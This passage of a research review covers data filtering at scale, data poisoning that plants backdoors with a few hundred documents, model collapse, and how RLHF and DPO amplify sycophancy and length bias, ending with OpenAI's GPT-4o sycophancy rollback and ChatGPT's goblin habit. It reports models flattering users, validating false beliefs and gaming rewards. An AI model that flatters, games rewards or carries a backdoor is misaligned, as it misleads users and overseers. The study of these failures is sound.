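They trained models of several sizes on each version for different lengths of time, repeating the data as needed. Their main measure was the average loss on three other collections of text: C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of synthetic texts.

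A model with 15 million weights did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the first four filtered versions, even after 100 billion training tokens, with no sign that the curves would cross. Models with 330 million weights or more eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filtered versions, and larger models did so sooner. A model with 1 billion weights trained on unfiltered data reached the lowest loss, 3.37. Results on question-answering benchmarks were noisier but broadly similar.

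The unfiltered sample still did better when Mohri and colleagues gave DCLM-Baseline 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had. They did this to address the objection that DCLM-Baseline had only about 14 million tokens left, too few for any sizeable model.

They then repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion weights. For a 1-billion-weight model, unfiltered data outperformed filtered data after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. With 80 million weights, unfiltered data did better on the smallest sample but never on the largest. With a larger sample, unfiltered data therefore needs a larger model as well as longer training to outperform filtered data.

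### Adding deliberate junk

To find out how much bad text a model can tolerate, the team added two kinds of junk to the sample. The first was random strings made from 10,000 invented words, each three to eight letters long. The second was new web pages with their words shuffled.

Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the smallest model. As the models grew, the harm from random strings shrank, and the shuffled pages began to help. At 330 million weights, models trained on the sample plus shuffled pages overtook the model trained on the sample alone after about 11 billion training tokens, except for the one trained on eight times as much shuffled text as normal text, which had not caught up by 100 billion. A shuffled page about France still has "France" and "Paris" near each other, so a large model can learn something from it.

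The shuffled pages had a drawback at the start of a document. Before a model has seen any words, it has no information about whether the page will be shuffled, and the extra data did not improve its predictions of the first token.

Mohri and colleagues explain the effect of size with a simple linear model that must learn several unrelated tasks, good and bad. If the tasks have strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … and the model has room for r of them, its lowest possible error is the unavoidable noise plus the sum of σ² over the tasks that do not fit. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the error above the noise is 1² = 1 if the model has room for two tasks, and zero if it has room for three. Junk therefore displaces useful material in a small model but not in a large enough one. Transformers are much more complicated, so the example illustrates the explanation but does not prove it.

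### Why the best filter depends on compute

The two sets of results are consistent because they involve different amounts of repetition. If a developer trains a model for 10 billion tokens on the 670-million-token sample, the model sees the unfiltered text 15 times, or the RefinedWeb version 115 times, or the DCLM-Baseline version about 710 times. At that point the model learns less from another pass through good text than from new text of lower quality. With a much smaller budget, the good text never runs out, so every low-quality page takes the place of a better one.

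Mohri and colleagues estimated how much compute it would take for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens to overtake RefinedWeb. They fitted two scaling laws to their crossing points, one assuming 600 training tokens per weight and the other four passes through the data. Both gave about 10³⁰ FLOPs (arithmetic operations). They cite an estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, 2,000 times less than that, and a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

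This is a very long extrapolation, because the pool is 24,000 times larger than the biggest sample in the experiments and contains more duplicates. For now, the result supports looser filters as compute budgets grow, but gives no reason for a developer with limited compute to stop filtering.

The result also depends on what kind of bad text the pool contains. Mohri and colleagues analysed this with a simplified model that gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the relevant training examples. If a share p of these examples is correct, and a filter keeps a fraction c of the correct ones and w of the wrong ones, filtering lowers the loss by

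−ln(p + (1 − p)·w/c)

A filter that keeps 80% of the correct examples and 20% of the wrong ones lowers the loss by 0.36 if 60% of the examples were correct to begin with, but by only 0.04 if 95% were. A filter raises the loss if it keeps a larger share of the wrong examples than of the correct ones.

As a rough check on Common Crawl, the team had a language model judge pages related to exam questions in four subjects. Pages supporting the right answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by more than ten to one, although most pages did neither. This is reassuring for astronomy and biology, but the check did not cover contested subjects or deliberate falsehoods. The experiments measured loss and benchmark accuracy, not whether models trained on unfiltered data are truthful or safe.

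### Small amounts of targeted harmful text

Data poisoning means planting documents in the training data to make a model misbehave. It can create a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. A model's tolerance of random junk in its training data does not protect it from poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments with a backdoor that disrupts the output of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. A few hundred poisoned documents were enough at every size. The attack worked just as well on the larger models, even though they trained on far more clean text and the poisoned share of their data was about twenty times smaller.

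The simplified model above suggests why. Random strings look nothing like what a user would type, so they have little influence on ordinary answers. But if a trigger appears in no clean document, the poisoned documents are the only relevant examples, and adding clean text on other subjects does not dilute them. Measuring the proportion of bad text in a dataset can therefore miss the danger. The experiments cover one simple kind of disruption, and more complicated behaviour might need a different number of documents.

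### Training on model-generated text

Web crawls increasingly contain text that language models wrote. If developers train each new model on text that the previous one wrote, rare material can gradually disappear. Researchers call this model collapse.

The basic mechanism is sampling error. Suppose a word appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 documents, there is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none contains the word. In that case, a second model that learned only the frequencies in those documents would never use the word, and neither would any model trained on the second model's output. Common words almost never disappear this way, so the losses are mostly unusual facts, styles and phrases.

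Keeping the real data prevents the word from disappearing. If every new model trains on the original 1,000 documents as well as 1,000 generated ones, at least one document in 2,000 will always contain the word. Language models do more than count words, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its speed. Real data also does not correct every error, and recycling generated text can spread quirks too, as with the goblin references in ChatGPT's outputs, which a later section covers.

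The no-filter experiments used web pages from before 2023, which probably contain little machine-generated text. Mohri and colleagues consider it unclear whether a larger share of it would do harm.

### Why small trial runs can mislead

Developers compare versions of a dataset on small models because a full training run for each version would take too much compute. Li and colleagues found that this worked well in DataComp-LM. Across ten datasets, the scores of models with 7 billion weights had a correlation of 0.84 with those of models with about 400 million weights, and 0.98 with those of models with 3 billion.

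That comparison used a fixed training recipe at each size. In practice, developers tune the settings to the chosen dataset before the final run. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, showed that these settings can determine which dataset gives the better model. They trained a model with 125 million weights on DCLM-Baseline and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original was better at one common learning rate, but raising the rate slightly made the stricter version better.

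A single training step shows how such a reversal can happen. If g is the gradient on the training data, v the gradient on the test data and η the learning rate, the test loss changes by approximately

−η·(v·g) + (η²/2)·(gᵀHg)

The first term measures how well training on the data moves the model in the right direction. The second, in which H describes the curvature of the test loss, measures the harm from taking too large a step. Suppose v·g is 1.0 for dataset A and 0.8 for dataset B, while gᵀHg is 8 for A and 2 for B. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0096 and B by 0.0079. At 0.1, B lowers it more than A does, by 0.07 compared with 0.06.

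Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶, ten to a hundred times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. These models learn slowly and perform poorly, but only their ranking of the datasets matters. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the larger models separately for each. The rank correlation between small and large models was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and rose above 0.92 for all three types of small model at the lower rates. The lower rates were still high enough to avoid serious rounding errors.

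The larger models had at most 1 billion weights, and every run passed through its data only once. Lowering the learning rate has therefore not been tested as a remedy for large models repeating scarce data, the setting where Mohri and colleagues found the most dramatic reversal. In that setting, a trial with a 15-million-weight model would favour filters that make a 1-billion-weight model worse, and a lower learning rate would not increase the small model's capacity to learn from the text those filters remove.

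## How bias in preference feedback becomes model behaviour

If the human choices behind preference feedback lean slightly towards flattery or long answers, post-training can turn that slight leaning into a strong habit.

The best-studied example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user even when this makes the answer less accurate. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of sycophancy, a case covered in the next section.

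### From human choices to a reward

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four steps:

1. A model that can already hold a conversation writes two answers to a prompt.
2. A human labeller picks the better one.
3. Engineers fit a reward model to many such choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward r.
4. The main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser changes the main model's weights to raise the scores. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting version.

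Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal rewards, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. It is trained with a cross-entropy loss that treats the labeller's choice as the correct label. Suppose a user states a false belief, and labellers prefer an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 55% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the reward model also gives the agreeing answer a 55% chance, which requires that answer's reward to be higher by ln(55/45) ≈ 0.20.

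The reward model has measured the labellers' bias accurately, so collecting more labels from the same people would only make the estimate of 0.20 more precise.

### How optimisation enlarges a small preference

In step 4, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The KL divergence measures drift. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets the price of drifting. The best possible solution has a simple form:

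new probability = old probability × e^(r/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by e^(0.20/β), which is the same as (55/45)^(1/β). If the starting model agrees with the user 30% of the time, the results are:

| β | Odds multiplied by | Agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 2.73 | 54% |
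| 0.05 | 55.3 | 96% |

Optimisation amplifies labellers' preferences in either direction. Labellers chose the answer that agreed with the user 55% of the time, but a model trained with β = 0.05 gives that answer 96% of the time. If they had preferred the correction by 55 to 45, the same training would have cut agreement to below 1%.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. In the example, doubling the rewards at β = 0.2 raises agreement to 76%. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different behaviour.

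### The conditions for amplification

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this process makes a model more sycophantic. Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training, and let m_agree and m_correct be the averages of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting answers. Their first result, for a single prompt, is

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m_agree − m_correct) / Z

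The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here. With β = 0.2 in the example, the formula gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.73 − 1) / 1.52 = 0.24, or 24 percentage points, which matches the rise from 30% to 54%.

The factor p(1 − p) is small when the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief. At β = 0.2, a model that initially agrees 1% of the time ends up agreeing only 2.7% of the time. Stronger optimisation can still cause a large increase, and at β = 0.05 the same model reaches 36%.

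When optimisation is weak, the direction of the change depends on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. When it is strong, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the direction instead. Suppose 30% of answers initially agree with the user and the rest correct them. Every correction has a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 2. Corrections score higher on average, and with weaker optimisation (β = 1) agreement falls to 21%. With stronger optimisation (β = 0.2) it rises to 86%, because e^(2/0.2) is so large that the rare high-scoring answers outweigh the corrections. A trial run with weak optimisation can therefore show agreement falling when stronger optimisation would increase it.

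The next theorems show how the reward gap arises from labellers' choices. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices, the average reward favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction are positive. Choosing agreement in most comparisons is not enough to guarantee this. For example, labellers might compare ten agreeing answers with the same correction, preferring nine of them by 60 to 40 and rejecting the tenth by 99 to 1. They would choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average log-odds would be −0.09, so the average reward would favour correction.

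If the Bradley-Terry model fits badly, the labellers' bias must outweigh the model's error. When all the choice probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ and the model's average error in predicting them is ε, the reward gap is at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). With δ = 0.2 and an average error of one percentage point, the subtracted term is about 0.06. A 55-to-45 bias towards agreement has log-odds of about 0.20, so it would still produce a reward that favours agreement.

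Shapira and colleagues also found a similar effect in best-of-N selection, which draws N answers from an unchanged model and returns the one with the highest reward. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, selecting from four answers would raise the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 76%.

To test the theory, they added false beliefs to factual questions and had a model write 64 answers agreeing with the belief and 64 correcting it for each question. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On these prompts, best-of-N selection made agreement more common as N grew, and on the others it made agreement less common, which supports the predicted direction. Because the reward models favoured correction on most prompts, the effect on a whole product depends on which prompts its users write. They had instructed the model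 to agree or correct, and answers written without that instruction might score differently.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β × ln(m_agree / m_correct), or zero if this is negative

In the first example λ is 0.20, which cancels the labellers' bias and leaves agreement at its starting rate of 30%. They prove that, among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the corrected model is the closest to the one uncorrected RLHF would have produced. A different penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts.

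The method needs a detector that identifies, during training, when the user is wrong and the answer agrees with them. Any such detector makes errors, and optimisation may exploit them. The team did not train a model with the correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward lowered sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Even a perfect correction would not remove the starting model's existing sycophancy.

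### Whether preference datasets reward agreement

The theory shows what follows if labellers favour agreement. Empirically, whether they actually do depends on the kind of agreement and the dataset.

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a set of tests for answers that protect the user's self-image at the expense of useful advice. They applied it to 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept a questionable premise or to avoid recommending real action.

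In the same tests, language models accepted the user's framing in 90% of answers and human advisers in 60%. Labellers showed no preference for accepting the framing, so their preferences don't explain that 30-point gap. Models also offered emotional validation more often, in 76% of answers against 22% for human advisers, and this gap fits the preference data better.

Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was in three datasets of human choices. HH-RLHF comes from crowd workers, Chatbot Arena from visitors to a public website, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries. The agreeableness gap is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more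 agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

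In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. Outside these ties, labellers chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. A bias of 55 to 45 is therefore realistic, although the answers also differed in other ways that could have influenced labellers' choices.

Much of this preference is appropriate, since it appears when the user is right. The main exception is Chatbot Arena, whose users clearly favoured answers that supported invalid moral claims. Even appropriate choices could teach a reward model that agreement is good in general. Agreement would then be a spurious cue, like the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test whether this happens, because they did not train models on the three datasets.

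They did test amplification with an automated judge in place of human labellers. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. For each value, they instructed one judge to emphasise it and another to favour its opposite. They then trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on each judge's scores, using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

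Models trained with the emphasised values more often agreed inappropriately, and the gap grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. This growth fits the amplification account, since the judges' instructions stayed fixed while training continued. But the effect is small, and values picked at random also sometimes raised sycophancy and sometimes lowered it.

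### Sycophancy from pairs that look neutral

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the preference data contained almost no visible bias towards agreement. They studied OLMo 3, a 7-billion-weight model whose developers published a version after each stage of post-training. They took 1,000 exam questions that the model answered correctly and followed each answer with pushback such as "Are you sure?". The model changed a right answer to a wrong one in 12% of cases before preference training and 32% afterwards.

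OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Solving the formula for the optimum for r gives

r = β × ln(new probability / old probability)

plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Engineers insert this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the main model on the pairs directly.

For about half the pairs, the chosen answer came from Qwen3-32B, a fairly large model, and the rejected answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny one. The developers assumed the larger model's answers would usually be better, and nobody judged the answers individually. A language model graded all the preference data and marked 5.93% of chosen answers and 6.41% of rejected ones as agreeing with the user. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

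Training on the large-versus-tiny pairs alone still made the model sycophantic, at a rate of 35%. When the chosen and rejected labels were swapped, the rate was 0.6%. The team then trained 15 models with different pairs of teacher models (the models that wrote the answers). The higher the ratio of the chosen teacher's sycophancy to the rejected teacher's, the more sycophantic the trained model became. This ratio explained about three quarters of the variation.

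The proposed explanation starts from the reward that best fits such labels, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chosen teacher's probability of giving an answer to the rejected teacher's. This reward favours whatever the chosen teacher does more often than the rejected one. On the pushback test, Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. The signal seems to be spread thinly over many pairs, although it is unclear how ordinary answers carry it.

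The amplification formula applies to a reward from any source, so these results do not contradict it. They show that labellers who favour agreement are only one possible source, and that counting agreeable answers in a dataset can miss another. Training on the chosen answers alone raised sycophancy less than half as much, so the comparison with the rejected answers matters. Six other methods that learn from such comparisons raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO.

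### Sycophancy before preference training

Much of a model's sycophancy may already be present before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models at each published stage of training. Before preference training, each had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating sample conversations. The table shows sycophancy scores before and after preference training:

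| Model | Giving up correct answers | Matching the user's opinions | Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% → 48.0% | 91.8% → 91.8% | 76.6% → 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% → 63.8% | 79.6% → 81.8% | 83.9% → 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% → 45.1% | 84.8% → 92.0% | 74.5% → 73.7% |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On ELEPHANT, most of the rise came before preference training. Tülu 3's score, for example, rose from 47.5% after pretraining to 74.5% after supervised fine-tuning.

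Blank and colleagues found a much larger increase for OLMo 3 on a similar test, 20 points compared with Yang and colleagues' 3.3. One likely reason is that Blank and colleagues used short objections, while Yang and colleagues also used rebuttals with arguments and citations, which had already swayed the model in 60.5% of cases before preference training. In both studies, Tülu 3 became slightly less likely to abandon correct answers. When Blank and colleagues replaced its preference data with large-versus-tiny pairs, its sycophancy more than doubled. The effect of preference training therefore depends on how developers build the pairs.

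Yang and colleagues' results do not fully rule out human preferences as a source of bias. Much of the fine-tuning data came from other language models that had already been through preference training. All three pipelines also used DPO or a closely related method, so the results do not cover training with a separate reward model.

### Length bias

Length bias works the same way as sycophancy. If a reward model adds 0.20 for every extra 100 tokens, then training at β = 0.05 multiplies the probability of an answer, relative to one 100 tokens shorter, by about 55.

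Reward models learn to favour longer answers. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the scores of a standard Bradley-Terry reward model had a correlation of 0.53 with answer length. The main model then learns to get higher scores by writing longer answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a run in which ordinary GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

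Penalising long answers to correct a bias towards length can make a model less accurate and more confident. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model with a penalty proportional to the number of tokens. They compared three penalty strengths, including zero, with four random seeds each. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The same training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

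A length penalty can make a model sound more confident, an effect called reward bias substitution, because hedging takes words and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. The penalty could also encourage sycophancy. In a separate analysis of eight models' replies to people who were at fault in a dispute, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy in these training runs.

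### Over-optimisation

The examples so far assume that the reward model measures labellers' preferences accurately. Real reward models also make errors, and strong optimisation pushes the trained model towards answers that they overrate. Over-optimisation begins when the reward keeps rising but true quality starts to fall.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) measured this with a large set of artificial labels. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a fixed "gold" reward model replaced the human labellers, so the team could measure true quality exactly. As the trained model moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from that point, then declined.

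A simple curve with this shape is R = d(a − b·d), where R is the true reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence. With made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when the KL divergence is 25 and returns to zero at 100. A developer who watched only the learned reward would see no reason to stop at the peak.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that DPO and similar methods also get worse when the model drifts too far. Training on a flawed reward doesn't always improve true quality, even at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model earned reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Its reward climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed near zero. That reward was a hand-written formula, so the experiment shows the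 general danger of optimising a poor measure but does not test human feedback.

### The track record of the fixes

The drift penalty is by far the most widely used remedy. It is part of the standard RLHF objective, and DPO inherits it through β, so published runs such as OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 include a form of it. It limits how much a bias grows but never reverses it, and it limits useful learning in the same way. Its effectiveness depends on choosing β well, which is difficult when the learned reward does not show that the peak is near.

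Length correction has been tested in the most experiments, but their results conflict. The rescaled reward in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* kept Qwen3-8B's answers at 1,178 tokens while the model's score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This is the most promising result, because ordinary GRPO with the same goal doubled the length. Correcting the reward model itself achieved less in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, where the correlation with length fell only from 0.53 to 0.47.

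Independent checks have been less encouraging. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published correction on five reward models. Across all prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and answer length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias.

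They also proved that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or went too far, because the outcome depends on what the main model writes after training. Of the 30 papers on bias correction that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, none reported enough to establish that a correction had worked without side effects. A convincing test would require training the main model and then measuring the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of its answers together.

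Reward-model ensembles score each answer with several reward models and combine the results. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) cites Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward errors but do not end it, because the members share many of those errors. Averaging removes errors that differ between models but not a bias in the labels, since five reward models trained on the same 55-to-45 choices would all learn a reward difference of about 0.20.

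Better labelling instructions would target that bias directly, but there is only indirect evidence that they work. Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values, shows much less preference for agreement than the other two datasets. It also differs from them in its annotators, prompts and answers, so its instructions may not explain the difference. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who label answers to their own prompts reward agreement more, because they may share the misconception in the prompt. Nobody has tested either idea by having different groups label the same pairs and training a model on each set of labels.

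Filtering out bad pairs did not reduce sycophancy in the one detailed test. Blank and colleagues deleted 60,000 pairs from OLMo 3's data, using a method that had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63% when it deleted 30,000 pairs. A random sample of 75,000 of the large-versus-tiny pairs was enough to produce the full sycophancy effect, so a filter would have to remove most of the data.

Changing how developers build the pairs worked better. When GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from a pool of 23 models, training on those pairs alone caused less than half the increase in sycophancy. Tülu 3's developers used a similar approach in published training runs, with a GPT model judging answers from a varied pool. But the evidence that it limits sycophancy comes from one team, one kind of test and models with 7 to 8 billion weights.

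## Two ChatGPT failures traced to reward signals

OpenAI has published explanations of two unwanted habits that ChatGPT picked up in post-training. In April 2025 ChatGPT began flattering users excessively, and between late 2025 and April 2026 successive models mentioned goblins more and more often. OpenAI traced both habits to reward signals, but its evidence is much stronger for the goblin habit.

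### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) recounts the episode, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

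OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory (information from a user's earlier conversations) and added fresher data, among other things.

Engineers tested such changes separately, then together in one model. The results on mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good. OpenAI's written guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

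The company then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one candidate, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. The test was not an independent check on the new reward, because it also used thumbs ratings. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a flattering model scores well both in training and in the test.

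OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results and later called this the wrong decision.

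By Sunday 27 April, the problem was obvious. That night, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### Why separate tests could miss the problem

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller explanation of 2 May was more tentative, giving an "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the sycophancy together. OpenAI believed that these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift.

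A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.2. The lead is 0.3 after one change and 0.1 after two, but after all three the flattering answer leads by 0.1. Suppose also that the starting model flatters 30% of the time and β = 0.05. The amplification formula from the previous section then gives 0.1% flattering answers after one change, 5.5% after two and 76% after three, so testing each change alone would not reveal the problem.

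Research outside OpenAI makes two parts of the explanation more plausible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters' preference for the more agreeable answer grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Ordinary users' votes can therefore favour agreement more strongly when mistakes matter more. Among the crowd workers behind HH-RLHF, however, the preference fell from 12.5 points to 2.9.

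OpenAI had also seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. A conversation with a different persona also raised it, while a long analytical text on other topics lowered it slightly. Personal context can therefore increase sycophancy without further training, though these tests did not use ChatGPT's memory feature or the April model.

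Later papers often repeat OpenAI's tentative diagnosis as if it were settled. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) mentions only the thumbs signal, and *M-CARE* (2026), a catalogue of AI misbehaviour, presents a miscalibrated feedback loop as the established cause. Both rely on OpenAI's statements, so neither adds independent evidence. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also name a single cause, too much weight on exchanges that users liked, but their information comes from inside the company too.

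### What the rollback left in place

The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Changes that first appeared in HH therefore cannot explain the sycophancy already present in GG.

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 and was less validating. Some users found it cold and missed the old model. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and in October its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like GPT-4o, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. Users' approval therefore still shaped the product through OpenAI's business decisions, whatever weight it had in training.

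### The search for the goblins

The goblin habit emerged more slowly. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Typical examples in Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) are "sensible little goblin" and "brutal little goblin of a dynamic".

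OpenAI did not find these numbers especially alarming. But GPT-5.4 used the words even more, and this time the company found that goblin mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a response without that personality.

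The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, which might lead any model to mention goblins. To find out whether training was responsible, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the rewards for reinforcement learning answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those for answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the answers containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

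Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks as the reason the goblin answers scored higher. But those answers may also have been more playful in other ways, and the playfulness, rather than the word "goblin", may have raised their scores. Training would still have made goblins more common, because they appeared in the answers that earned high rewards. OpenAI did not publish how much higher the goblin answers scored.

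Mother Jones attributes the high scores to human evaluators, but OpenAI did not specify whether people or software judged how nerdy an answer was.

### How the habit spread beyond one personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. Yet as mentions of goblins became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the prompt. For example, if mentions doubled from 100 to 200 per 1,000 Nerdy answers, they might also have doubled from 1 to 2 per 1,000 other answers. Most mentions could therefore still come from Nerdy answers even as they became more common in the others.

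A model uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so a change that makes a word more likely in one setting can make it more likely in others. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that rewarded behaviour will appear only in the setting where it was rewarded.

Reusing the model's answers could spread the habit further. OpenAI described a loop:

1. The reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain goblins.
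2. The model writes more answers with goblins during reinforcement learning.
3. Engineers include some of the model's answers in the data for supervised fine-tuning.
4. A model that imitates these answers learns to mention goblins, even if no reward in its own training favours them.

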